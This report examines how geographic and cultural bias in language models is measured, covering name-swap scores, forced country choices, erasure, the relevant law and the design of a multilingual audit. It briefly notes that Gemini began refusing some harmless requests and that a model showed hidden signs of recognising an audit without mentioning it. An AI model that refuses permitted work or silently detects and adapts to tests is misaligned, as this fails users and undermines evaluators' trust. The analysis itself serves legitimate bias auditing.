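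Each label has a weight *w_k*, which is higher for more favourable labels. In the credibility task, "credible" counts 2 and "not credible" counts 1. For country *e* in sentence *t*, the raw score is the average weight under the model's probabilities,

*s*(*e*, *t*) = Σ_k *w_k* *P*(*k* | *t*, *e*)

The researchers then compare this with the scores of all other countries in the same sentence:

*δ*(*e*, *t*) = (*s*(*e*, *t*) − *μ_t*) / *σ_t*

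where *μ_t* is the average score and *σ_t* the standard deviation. A country's bias score is its average *δ* over all sentences, and a positive score means that its name pushes the model towards favourable labels.

Dividing by *σ_t* hides how much the predictions change. Suppose that in one sentence the model gives the average country a 20% chance of being credible, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and gives Sweden 30%. In another, the average is 2%, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and Sweden gets 3%. Sweden's *δ* is +2 both times, although only the first difference could plausibly matter. The final score therefore measures how consistently a country comes out ahead of the others, so a high score doesn't show that its lead is large.

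### What the swapped names showed

Wealthy Western countries averaged 0.277, while countries of the Global South averaged −0.053. Sweden had the highest score (+0.62), followed by Denmark, while North Korea (−1.26) and the Gaza Strip (−1.01) had the lowest. The richest fifth of countries had positive scores in all four tasks and the poorest fifth had negative ones.

The contrast was sharpest in the humanitarian task, where the claim that the text settles the answer is also weakest. An example sentence describes blocked aid and mass displacement in areas governed by X, and the model must choose among four levels of urgency. The sentence rules out "low", but a reader could defend either "high" or "critical", and might reasonably expect the same blockade to do more harm in a poor country. The models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.451 in this task, compared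 with 0.868 for credibility. The gap between rich and poor countries also appears in the credibility task, where this objection is weaker.

In the international law task, models treated some prominent countries unfavourably. The United States, China, Russia and Britain all scored poorly, while Ukraine and Taiwan scored much better. Israel averaged +0.149 in the other three tasks and −0.427 in this one. A single score averaged over all four tasks would hide such differences. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that models associate prominence and military activity with breaking the law.

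Larger models had higher bias scores on average, at 0.105 compared with 0.076 for smaller ones. Because of the standardisation, this could mean that larger models rank names more consistently, even if their predictions change no more than those of smaller models.

The evidence that post-training reduces bias is weak. The average size of the scores was 0.432 for base models and 0.346 for post-trained ones, but the standardised effect was 0.086, which is negligible on the researchers' scale. The paper also reports the same two averages for the variation between languages, so one of the two results may be a mistake.

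Prompts in Chinese and Russian didn't reverse the preference for Western countries. Chinese names averaged 0.021 in English and −0.054 in Chinese, and Russian names averaged 0.001 in English and −0.031 in Russian. These differences are small, but they go against the idea that a model judges a country more favourably in that country's language. In CROQ, by contrast, models name a country much more often when the question is in one of its official languages. Using a country's language can therefore make a model name it more often without making the model judge it more favourably, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

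However, the bias scores in Chinese (0.085) and Russian (0.088) were less than half the English score (0.203). The models were also less accurate in both languages. More errors would make the order of countries less consistent from sentence to sentence, which would lower the score even if the models were no fairer.

The scores also have no simple relationship with mistakes, since accuracy tended to be lower for names with strongly positive scores as well as strongly negative ones. F1 for North Korea was 0.10 below average, but most countries were close to the average, and replacing all names with "X" made no significant difference overall.

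To show that their artificial sentences are realistic, the researchers compared them with real text and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.98. Those comparisons covered politicians, parties, companies and news outlets, but not countries. The models all have open weights and date from 2023 to April 2025, so the results may not hold for the latest models. The researchers also asked the models only for labels, so the tests can't show whether a model that marks down North Korea in a classification task would describe North Koreans unfairly in a story.

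### Forcing a choice between two countries

Another way to hold frequency fixed is to name two countries and make the model pick one. An open question such as "Which country has the best bread?" mixes frequency with valence, because a model that rarely mentions Kyrgyzstan won't name it even if it would rate Kyrgyz bread highly. If the prompt names both Kyrgyzstan and France, the model doesn't have to supply either name.

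In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) used this design for 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. They wrote 311 comparisons, including "Which country is safer?" and which country has "smellier people", and ran them on 197 countries and on states, cities and neighbourhoods. They told the model to answer with one of the two names, adding "You have to pick one."

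Since models can favour the place listed first, every pair appeared in both orders. A country gained one point if the model chose it both times, lost one if the model rejected it both times, and got zero if the results were split. Scores could range from −196 to 196. Ties and refusals made up about 16% of the country comparisons and were most common for insulting questions, such as those about ugliness or stupidity.

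High-income countries ranked highest on many questions, and African countries often ranked near the bottom. Kerche and colleagues interpret the results through five types of bias.

| Type | Proposed explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some places have far more text that is easy to collect, especially in English | France ranks first for bread |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together, whatever the evidence | Chad ranks last for where people are smarter |
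| Averaging | The model condenses many sources into one common impression | Iran ranks first for poetry |
| Trope | Mild stereotypes survive because safety training targets hateful ones | Costa Rica ranks first for "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for a quality that is hard to measure | The United States ranks high for entrepreneurial spirit, perhaps because of its start-up funding |

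The types are useful as hypotheses, but the study doesn't test them. The researchers had no access to the training data and describe their reading as interpretive. They attribute Iran's first place for poetry to a narrow set of sources that keep mentioning poets such as Rumi, and Western Sahara's last place for musicians to sparse coverage. If thin data can push a country to either end of a ranking, it doesn't explain much until someone measures what the data contain. Iran's result suggests that a country can rank highly on one quality even if most English-language coverage of it concerns sanctions and politics.

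The title of the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* overstates the evidence. Showing amplification requires comparing the model's choices with its training text or with people's answers, and the researchers made neither comparison.

### What a forced answer can show

If a model repeatedly picks France over Chad, whichever is listed first, it has a stable preference between them when forced to choose. This matters for software that makes such choices, such as a tool that shortlists suppliers from different countries. This result is less informative about ordinary conversation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it gave a long answer that discussed several criteria.

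A forced choice also hides the strength of a preference. The study set the temperature to 0.1, which makes the model choose the more likely option far more often. If the model gives France 55% and Germany 45%, and each name is a single token, it would choose France about 88% of the time. A country can therefore gain a large lead from many small preferences, and the map looks the same as one produced by strong contempt for the countries at the bottom.

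The preferences don't always form a consistent ranking either. The researchers found that a model can choose country A over B and B over C, but then C over A. So a country's total is better understood as its record against all the others than as its position on a scale of, say, safety.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows what happens when a score ignores which country the model chooses. Its framework, FAZE, gave ten models 100 questions each, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from Britain. Many of the prompts demanded a single word. The score is

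FAZE = 10 × (*N* − *N*_unknown) / *N*

where *N* is the number of questions and *N*_unknown the number of answers in which the model declined to choose or treated both options as equal. GPT-3.5 had the highest score, 9.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, 2.5.

A model that flipped a fair coin for every question would score 10, the worst possible result, although it favoured no region. A model that declined three quarters of the questions and chose the Western option in all the others would score 2.5. FAZE therefore measures willingness to choose without a good reason. That willingness is a fault in a hiring tool, but the score can't show which regions benefit from it. FAZE also penalises models for following the instruction to answer in one word.

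The researchers ran each question only once per model, between July and September 2024. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 2.5 runs from about 1.8 to 3.4. The four lowest scores, between 2.5 and 3.2, are too close to rank those models with any confidence.

Refusals affect other measures too. Manvi and colleagues multiply their bias score by the square of the share of questions a model answers, so refusing half of them cuts the score to a quarter if nothing else changes. Refusing to rate anyone's intelligence does avoid one harm, but a lower score could come from more refusals or from less biased answers. Reporting the refusal rate separately would show how much each contributed.

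A forced question can also make an unbiased result impossible. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) took about 650 UN Security Council resolutions that had passed, told four models that one of the five permanent members had vetoed each resolution, and asked which one was most likely to have done so. Since none of the resolutions had been vetoed, the researchers treat every answer that names a country as bias against it. But the question requires the model to name one, so even a model that spread its answers evenly would name each country about 130 times. Russia and the United States have also cast most of the vetoes in recent decades, so naming them may be a sensible guess.

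GPT-4o-mini blamed the United States for about 60% of the imaginary vetoes. In another of the study's tests, the model had to vote as each country on 66 resolutions that had failed, and its American votes were more supportive than the real ones had been. The model portrays the United States as obstructive in the first test and cooperative in the second, so Choi and colleagues would have reached opposite conclusions about it depending on which test they used alone.

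## When over-mention is a harm, in theory and in law

A count can show that a model names Japan more often than a reference distribution would, but not that this is unfair. Reaching that conclusion takes an argument with at least four premises:

1. The model names some countries more often than the reference does, and others less often.
2. That reference is the right one for the way people use the system.
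3. The gap reaches people.
4. The gap makes someone worse off or repeats an unjust pattern.

If all four hold, the over-mention looks unfair. But each can fail separately, so a critic who doubts the count needs a different answer from one who accepts it but thinks the over-mention is harmless.

### Gaps that come from the test

The simplest objection is that the auditor created the gap. A prompt that forces a choice, a database with few Malayalam dish names or a single run per question can each make a country look neglected. Only better measurement can fully answer this objection, but some gaps are too large to dismiss this way. Qadri and colleagues found no city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa in 280 travel answers. If those answers were independent, a region with a true mention rate above about 1% would appear in more than 95% of such samples.

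The answers weren't fully independent, because they came from prompts that used seven interests, such as art or spirituality, and four ways of setting up the application. The result is better evidence about those prompts than about travel advice in general.

### Whether models only mirror cultural influence

A defender of the models can accept that they mention Japan more than India but reject population as the baseline. Japanese food, films, comics and games are popular almost everywhere, so the difference may just reflect the world as it is. On this view, the imbalance an auditor finds by comparing mentions with population comes from the world and not from the model.

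The travel data give this objection some support. In the study by Qadri and colleagues, an answer named 2.4 of the world's 22 regions on average, and African regions received about 3% of these mentions. Africa has about 19% of the world's population but only about 5% of international tourist arrivals. Most of the gap disappears when mentions are compared with arrivals instead of population. Some of it remains, because Kenya and Tanzania attract tourists and the model never suggested a city in either.

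A country's influence doesn't fully explain how often models mention it. In CROQ's comparison of base and post-trained models, mentions of Japan rose in all eight models after post-training, though Japan's influence on the world can't have changed between the two versions.

Restaurants allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare recommendations with actual visits. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for places to eat in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities, on behalf of 320 invented users. In one version of the test, each prompt listed 100 real venues, and the model had to choose ten. Compared with visits estimated from phone location data, the models favoured independent restaurants and bars over fast food and chains, and recommended McDonald's far less often than its share of visits would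 predict.

The number of Yelp reviews was a much better predictor of whether a venue got any recommendation than its number of visits or average rating (the regression coefficients were 0.330, 0.114 and 0.023, respectively). The models' recommendations therefore seem to depend more on how much people write about a place than on how often they go there or how much they like it.

Even if a model's outputs matched countries' real influence exactly, influence could be the wrong standard for judging them. It suits a request for the world's most influential cuisines, but someone who asks which city to visit wants one they will enjoy. Some countries also owe part of their influence to wealth or empire. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) found that disparities in generated stories and travel recommendations reflect existing economic inequalities, and it treats this as a problem. The objection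 that over-mention only reflects real influence works for questions about fame or influence. For other questions, its defenders still have to explain why influence is a good guide to what the user needs.

### Whether the gap reaches anyone

A user who gets a narrow answer can ask for more, try another chatbot or buy a guidebook. If most people do this, a skewed answer has little effect.

Trying another chatbot may not help much. When Chen and colleagues gave five models the same lists of venues, all five left out the same 18.8% for every user profile. If the models' omissions had been independent, the figure would have been 2.0%. Web search didn't help either. In a test without lists, GPT-6 Luna left out at least as many venues with web search as without it, and significantly more in three of the five cities.

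Asking for more suggestions is a better remedy, at least for someone who realises that the answer is narrow. A traveller who receives three attractive European cities has no obvious reason to wonder about Dakar. The study used invented users, so it can't show how many real users ask a follow-up question or where they end up eating. Recommendations plausibly influence where people travel and eat, since people often act on such suggestions, but none of these studies followed users from the recommendation to the booking.

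### Who loses when a model recommends somewhere else

An answer about a Japanese dance takes nothing away from Ghana, so it is hard to identify anyone who is worse off. They are easier to identify when places compete for something limited. A family with one holiday a year can't visit every city, and a baker with enough money for one shop has to choose a town.

*Unequal Opportunities* (2025) examined choices of this kind in the United States by asking models to recommend cities and towns for relocation, tourism and starting a business. Some prompts were real posts from the discussion site Reddit. *Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* (2025) reproduces one from a person looking for the best city in Oregon for a coffee bookstore, and another from a family who want a cheap, quiet town near a lake in Michigan. The study found consistent demographic biases in which places the models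 recommended, and warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect that could widen economic disparities.

The feared mechanism is a feedback loop in which a recommended town attracts newcomers and businesses, people write more about it, and later models learn from that text and recommend it more. Testing models at one point in time can show that the starting conditions exist, but not that the loop is occurring.

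The measurements can also leave out the places with the most to lose. One of the study's measures is the Theil index, which economists use for income inequality. It equals log *M* minus the unnormalised entropy, where *M* is the number of different towns recommended. Like normalised entropy, it ignores towns that are never recommended, so a model that always recommended the same five towns in Oregon equally often would score 0, which means perfect equality.

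Chen and colleagues estimated the money at stake for restaurants. They supposed that a share *α* of visits in each neighbourhood would follow the models' recommendations instead of people's present habits:

change in visits = *α* × (share of recommendations − share of present visits) × all visits

They then multiplied the change by the venue's median spending per transaction. With *α* at 10%, an average independent restaurant gains about $14,300 a year, and an average McDonald's loses about $42,400.

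The amounts depend heavily on the assumed 10%, because any venue that the models never recommend loses exactly 10% of its visits, whatever its customers are like. The direction of the shift is more informative, and it complicates the warning about the rich getting richer. Individual venues with more reviews and higher prices are more likely to be recommended, but in the simulation money moves from large chains to independent businesses. Many people would welcome that, although customers who need cheap food might not.

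The share of ignored venues also isn't enough to establish whether the recommendations are unfair. Across all user profiles, the models never recommended 41.5% of the venues on their lists, but a critic who sent everyone to the same ten excellent restaurants would ignore 90% of a list of 100. The stronger objection is that the models seem to choose venues by how many reviews they have, which is a poor substitute for a critic's judgement.

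The stakes are higher in education, because a choice of university can commit a family to years of fees. *Where Should I Study?* collected over 25,000 recommendations from three models for 360 invented students, who differed in gender, nationality and economic status. The models disproportionately favoured universities in the Global North. Both the student and an overlooked university could lose, but only if that university would have suited the student better.

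### When a harm has a good reason

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A travel assistant that leaves out a city in a war zone costs the city's hotels money, but the omission is justified. The argument needs the further premise that the system could have given a better answer and nothing justified the worse one.

Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure includes this comparison. They define erasure as the de-emphasis of a target, in an output that should reflect certain knowledge, compared with an alternative that does less to reproduce an undesirable pattern. Anyone who alleges erasure has to specify the target, the object of analysis, the background conditions, the base knowledge, the alternative and the de-emphasis.

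Their own example is a news summary that ends with a man who "died in an officer-involved shooting". The summary is the object of analysis, and the target is the role of the police, which the wording de-emphasizes by hiding who fired. The base knowledge is the original article, since it would be unfair to fault a summary for omitting something the article never contained. The background condition is that news media habitually play down police violence. A better alternative would state that police officers shot and killed him.

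The table applies the six components to two invented systems.

| Component | Travel assistant that never suggests African cities | Quiz writer that likes Japanese festivals |
|---|---|---|
| Target: who or what the output plays down | African cities and the people there who live from tourism | The festivals of every other country |
| Object of analysis: where the auditor looks | Answers to questions such as "I like museums. Which city should I visit?" | Quiz questions about festivals |
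| Background conditions: patterns that shouldn't continue | Western media have long neglected Africa as a place of culture | None that clearly fits, since Japan crowds out French festivals as well as Ghanaian ones |
| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | Cities that suit the user's interest | Festivals around the world |
| Alternative: a better output | Cairo also comes up for museums, and Dakar for art | The quiz covers more countries |
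| De-emphasis: how the output falls short | African cities never appear, while London and Paris keep coming up | Other countries get fewer questions |

The travel assistant is easier to fault because the auditor can fill in every row with something specific. Identifiable people could lose income, and adding Cairo would probably also give a museum lover a better answer. The omission is also total, so the choice of reference matters less.

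It's hard to say who the quiz makes worse off. A player who learns about Kyoto's Gion festival has learned something true and interesting, and organisers of festivals elsewhere lose almost nothing. The quiz may be repetitive, which is a reason to improve it, but that doesn't necessarily make it unfair. This would change if schools in many countries used the quiz as their main material on world cultures. Pupils in Accra could then go through school without seeing a Ghanaian festival in it, and the long history of foreign textbooks in African schools would supply the missing background condition.

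Neither verdict depends on which system has the larger ratio of mentions to population. The quiz could even have the higher erasure score under the measure of Schwöbel and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that the papers rarely state the better alternative, so the reviewers often had to infer it from what each paper measured. The reviewers' definition doesn't settle what the better alternative is. Two auditors can still disagree about which historical patterns matter or what a good quiz contains, but they will at least know where they disagree.

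### Absent places and narrow portraits

Qadri and colleagues divide cultural erasure into omission, where a culture doesn't appear at all, and simplification, where it appears only in a one-dimensional version. Both occur in the travel answers they studied. Southern Asia came up often only for people interested in spirituality, and 68% of its mentions were of Varanasi, a holy city in India. The few African suggestions were mostly for people looking for "authentic" places. Users who named art, museums or architecture heard mainly about Europe.

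To study simplification more closely, the researchers had a language model describe 50 cities, 50 times each. Three crowdworkers checked each of the 2,500 descriptions for eight themes, including culture, economy, history and social issues. A theme counted as present if at least two of the three found it.

Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions said the most about culture were in the West, while nine of the ten with the least were in Africa or Asia. The pattern reversed for the economy, with African and Asian cities making up seven of the top ten and only two of the bottom ten. Qadri and colleagues connect this to Western media's long history of presenting the global North as a home of culture and the South as a site of development.

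About 21% of the African descriptions mentioned culture and 20% mentioned the economy, so the model didn't describe African cities mainly in economic terms. They stand out only in comparison with other continents. The economy had a higher share in Africa than on any other continent, and culture had a significantly lower share than in Europe and the Americas, though the difference from Asia was apparently not statistically significant.

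The economy theme covers trade, growth and financial centres as well as poverty, so a focus on it isn't always unfavourable. A description of Lagos as a business hub counts the same as one that dwells on its slums. The crowdworkers didn't record tone or accuracy, and one sample description wrongly says that Tokyo's Narita airport is named after a former prime minister rather than the city of Narita.

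### Variety that makes answers false

A developer who tries to fix over-mention can overcorrect. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Pictures of America's founding fathers had similar errors. Within days, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also begun refusing some harmless requests.

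The original aim was reasonable. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog hasn't specified an ethnicity, and a system that always draws a white person has a narrow default. The mistake was applying the same remedy to a prompt that already determined the person's ethnicity.

Text has the same problem. "What traditional dances exist?" has hundreds of true answers, so a model can vary the country without saying anything false. "Which country does flamenco come from?" has only one, so adding Ghana for balance would be an error. Many questions fall between these. A history of early computing can include countries other than Britain and the United States, but it can't accurately give every country an equal role.

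Requiring variety can also lead a model to give false answers to open questions if it doesn't know enough about the countries it has to add. When Chen and colleagues asked models for restaurants without supplying a list, they couldn't match 31.1% of the names to a real local venue. The rate was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews, which are the places a developer would want to add for balance. It was lower for newer models but still 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna. Invented names almost disappeared when the prompt included a list of real venues.

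A developer who wants more Ghanaian dances in the answers could likewise give the model a checked list of dances instead of an instruction to be diverse. But a list alone won't balance the answers, since the models left out 41.5% of the venues even when they were given a list of them. The developer would have to correct the model's choice of examples as well as its facts.

### European law on data and bias

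The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of the relevant laws, but its rule on biased data would not cover mention rates by themselves. The rule, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Their developers must examine training and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures against any they find. The data must also reflect the geographical setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires.

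A developer who trained an exam-marking system on Brazilian essays would therefore have to consider whether the data suited pupils in Portugal. The rule wouldn't require the system to mention Portugal more often, but mention counts could still serve as evidence. Suppose the system gives lower marks to essays about Ghanaian festivals because its training data included so few of them. That shortage would help explain why pupils with Ghanaian families were at a disadvantage, which is the kind of harm the law addresses.

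*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left these duties unchanged. It moved a related permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. That permission lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin, when they can't detect or correct bias in any other way. It now also covers systems that aren't high-risk and organisations that use AI systems built by others, but the text states that it doesn't oblige them to look for bias. An auditor who only counts countries in a model's answers doesn't need such data.

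The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review notes. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. An ordinary travel assistant or quiz writer is in neither group, so Article 10 won't apply to it even then.

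Developers of high-risk systems also lack official guidance on how to test for bias. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised European standards, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

### American guidance and audit law

NIST AI 600-1 comes closest to covering mention rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published this guide to the risks of generative AI in July 2024. One of the 12 risks it lists is "harmful bias and homogenization", which includes undesired uniformity in a model's outputs as well as worse performance for some groups or languages. A model that names the same few countries to everyone fits that description well. However, the guide is voluntary and sets no reference distribution or limit. A company could follow it without counting country mentions, by measuring some other kind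 of uniformity.

Other American rules are binding but concern how a system treats people. US housing law prohibits racial steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) examined this risk in AI housing search in four American cities, including Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, and found that local geography can strengthen or weaken the effect. The test for steering is whether recommendations change with the buyer's race. An assistant that never suggests a certain neighbourhood to anyone would pass this test, no matter how much the omission harms the neighbourhood.

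The restaurant study found a similar difference between users. Chen and colleagues gave every profile the same generous budget, but the models still sent the richest users to venues where a typical transaction cost $13.30 more than at the venues suggested to the poorest. Counting how often each restaurant came up would not reveal this, because the totals can stay the same even when the models send richer and poorer users to different restaurants.

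New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, would not cover mention rates. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit no more than a year before using the tool, and to publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

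impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of white applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. The law requires the employer to publish this figure but sets no minimum. The calculation uses neither the countries mentioned in the tool's output nor the countries applicants come from. If a hiring tool took every example in its interview questions from Japan but still selected the same people, its audit results would be identical.

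## Designing a multilingual fairness audit

An auditor has to choose and defend a standard for how often a model should mention a country, because no law sets one. Consider a fictional travel company that offers an assistant in Spanish, Hindi, Korean and Swahili, and wants to know whether it mentions African countries too rarely. An auditor could ask the assistant a few hundred questions in an afternoon and count the countries in its answers. Whether that count is meaningful depends mostly on decisions the auditor makes before asking the first question.

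### State the claim and the use

"The assistant is biased against Africa" is too vague to test. A testable version is "When customers ask for travel ideas without naming a place, the assistant recommends African cities less than half as often as their share of the company's catalogue would predict." It specifies who is asking, what the auditor counts and which result would refute the claim.

The threshold of one half is the smallest gap that would lead the company to change the assistant. The auditor needs a threshold because no model matches a reference distribution exactly, and a large enough audit will find a statistically significant gap for almost every country.

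An audit's claim should state what the model is used for, because a gap that does harm in travel advice may do almost none in a quiz about festivals. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, similarly begins its guidance with how to define a test's objectives.

### Write some questions in each language and translate others

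If the auditor writes every question in English and translates it, the questions in all four languages will carry English speakers' assumptions. A question about spring break presupposes a school calendar that most Indian families don't have. The set will also lack questions that rarely occur to English speakers. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, a 2025 survey of 2,024 studies, calls for local tests that reflect cultural nuances.

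Writing the questions separately in each language avoids this problem, but the topics can then differ between languages. If the Hindi questions are about pilgrimages and the Korean ones about shopping, the answers will differ even if the assistant treats the two languages identically.

Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, accepted this drawback to keep the local wording. The study used 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, and translated only the search terms that found them. Three native speakers had to agree on the stereotype in each post. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, then chose ten times between a stereotypical version of the post and a counter-stereotypical one. If *X* is the number of stereotypical choices, the score is

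*B* = 2|*X* − 5| / 10

Scores averaged 0.279 for posts from Australian communities and 0.220 for Canadian ones. Mexican posts averaged 0.329, and posts from Spain averaged 0.301. A test with one country per language would have missed these differences, though Sun doesn't attribute them to the countries because the posts also differ in topic. Averages across topics also hid that Spanish had the highest score for gender, while German had the highest for race and religion.

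The score is hard to interpret. Ten stereotypical choices out of ten give a score of 1, and so do ten counter-stereotypical ones, so the score measures how consistently a model leans one way but not which way. A model that chose at random with equal probability would average 0.246, because ten random choices rarely split evenly. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always averaged less than that, but their lower scores don't show that they are fairer than random choice, because Sun balanced the order of the two options and a model that always picked option A could score close to 0 without considering the content. An auditor should record the direction of each choice and calculate the score expected by chance.

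The travel audit combines both kinds of question. Local writers produce 60 questions in each language. Thirty stay in that language only, and translators put the other 30 into the remaining three languages. This gives each language 150 questions, drawn from 240 different questions overall. The Spanish writers come from several countries, because someone in Lima may want different things from a holiday than someone in Madrid.

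The audit limits each writer to ten questions. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) shows why such a limit is useful. The researchers examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers. It has 128 questions about Colombia, but 117 of them ask when a municipality was founded, and the researchers traced those 117 to a single contributor. Counting questions by country would suggest that the test covers Colombia well. Without the Colombian questions, only 234 questions, or 5.4% of the test, concern the Global South.

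Real users' prompts aren't automatically more representative. Zahra and colleagues also sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. These counts are more convincing than the paper's scores for cultural responsiveness, because raters agreed less often than chance would predict on two of the six scoring criteria, even after discussing their disagreements.

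### Let the assistant name no country

Half of the travel questions ask for a city, such as "I like museums. Which city should I visit?" The other half can be answered without naming one, such as "How do I plan a weekend around museums?" The auditor also reports results for each half separately, because only the second half can show how often the assistant would name a place when customers don't ask for one.

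Natural wording may also make a test harder to recognise. Zahra and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that in 7.6% of the turns in an automated audit, the model showed internal signs of recognising a test but didn't mention it. An instruction as unusual as CROQ's "Choose yourself the place" could lead a model to recognise the test, although nobody seems to have tested whether that changes the countries it names.

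The assistant answers every question ten times at its normal settings, which gives 1,500 answers per language and 6,000 in all.

### Fix the reference distribution in advance

The company sells trips to 1,000 cities, 100 of them in Africa. Its catalogue is a sensible reference because the assistant is supposed to recommend trips that customers can book. Tourist arrivals are a plausible alternative, and Africa receives about 5% of those.

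Suppose African cities get 3% of the recommendations. That is less than half of their 10% share of the catalogue, but more than half of their 5% share of arrivals. The claim that they get less than half their share therefore holds if the reference is the catalogue and fails if it is arrivals. An auditor who chooses the reference after seeing the 3% can choose whether the claim holds.

The auditor therefore writes a dated plan before collecting any answers. In it, the auditor sets the threshold and chooses the catalogue as the main reference and arrivals as a secondary one. The plan also includes the rule that only the first city counts when an answer recommends several. The plan can't make the catalogue fair, so someone has to check the catalogue's fairness separately.

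### Record frequency, valence and accuracy separately

A program records the first city named in each answer and the country it is in. Native speakers then read a sample of the answers and rate how favourably the assistant describes the city. People who know the city check the facts, such as whether a museum mentioned in the answer exists. The auditor keeps the three results separate because a single fairness score could rise when the assistant mentions Dakar more often, even if it gets the city's museums wrong.

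Spontaneous recommendations will probably mention too few African cities for the auditor to judge their tone, the same problem as with the rarely named country in the earlier crime story example. So the auditor also requests 30 descriptions of each of 40 cities, in every language.

Local names in a description are weak evidence that it is accurate or specific. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs about 18 occupations from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, including stories, news articles and completed sentences. Another model extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as foods, festivals and personal names, from the stories and articles and rated how relevant each was to the cultural context associated with each language. On average, markers from each language scored highest for that language's context, which looks like evidence of cultural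 understanding.

The researchers then trained a classifier to guess the language in which each marker had appeared. It was right 99% of the time with the original wording, 72% after translation into English, and 56% after they also masked the names. Guessing at random would give 33%. Much of the difference between the outputs is therefore in wording and names. But masking also removes real cultural information, because "Beijing" refers to a place that matters in the story. The fall to 56% therefore doesn't show that the models understand little. The markers also came from only 6.6% of the stories and articles.

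The same study suggests that an auditor can let a program identify cultural markers but not rate relevance. Human raters agreed with 80% of the model's decisions about what counts as a cultural marker. They agreed much less with its relevance ratings, where the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28.

In the travel audit, the auditor can replace the city names in descriptions of Dakar and Accra with "this city" and ask residents to tell the descriptions apart. If they can't, the descriptions are interchangeable, even if every sentence in them is true.

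### Add controls

Each control changes one thing, so that the auditor can rule out another explanation for a gap.

| Control | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| State the user's place | Add "I live in Nairobi" or "I live in Seoul" to the same question | Does the assistant respond to the user's location or only to the language? |
| Swap the names | "A friend suggests Dakar for a weekend of museums. Is that a good idea?", then the same with another city | Does the city's name change the assistant's judgement? |
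| Reword in the same language | "Which city has great museums?" and "Where should a museum lover go?" | Would different wording produce the same gap without a change of language? |
| Plant a known effect | Replace 5% of the cities in a copy of the answers with African ones | Would the program detect a real difference? |

To test the effect of the stated place, the auditor uses the earlier test that varies language and location separately. The name swap needs two cities with comparable museums, because otherwise a less enthusiastic answer about Dakar might be accurate rather than biased.

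Rewording matters because scores can change even when the language doesn't. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested ten open models on 362 English items and machine translations of them into seven languages. Each item has a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. If ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two, the stereotype score is

*e*^ℓ₊ / (*e*^ℓ₊ + *e*^ℓ₋)

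A score of 0.5 means the model has no preference. The average score was 0.536 in English and lower in all 70 pairings of a model with another language, falling to 0.505 in Swahili. An auditor who compared only the averages would conclude that the models are less biased in Swahili than in English.

To find out how much of the drop was noise from rewording, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had a language model rewrite 100 of them. This changed a model's average by about 0.008. Rewording could therefore explain the Spanish drop of 0.007, but clearly not the drops of between 0.026 and 0.030 in Hindi, Korean and Swahili.

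The models' preferences on individual items were about as strong in other languages as in English, but often on different items or in the opposite direction. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so even the real drops in the average score don't show that the models are fairer.

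The evidence suggests that neither noise nor poor translation fully explains why scores in other languages correlate weakly with English scores. Translated items' scores before and after rewording in the same language correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. Among the 69% of translations that a language model judged fully faithful, the correlation with English was still only 0.27. However, no native speaker checked the translations. The items also come from English tests, so the study can't measure stereotypes that matter mainly in Hindi or Swahili.

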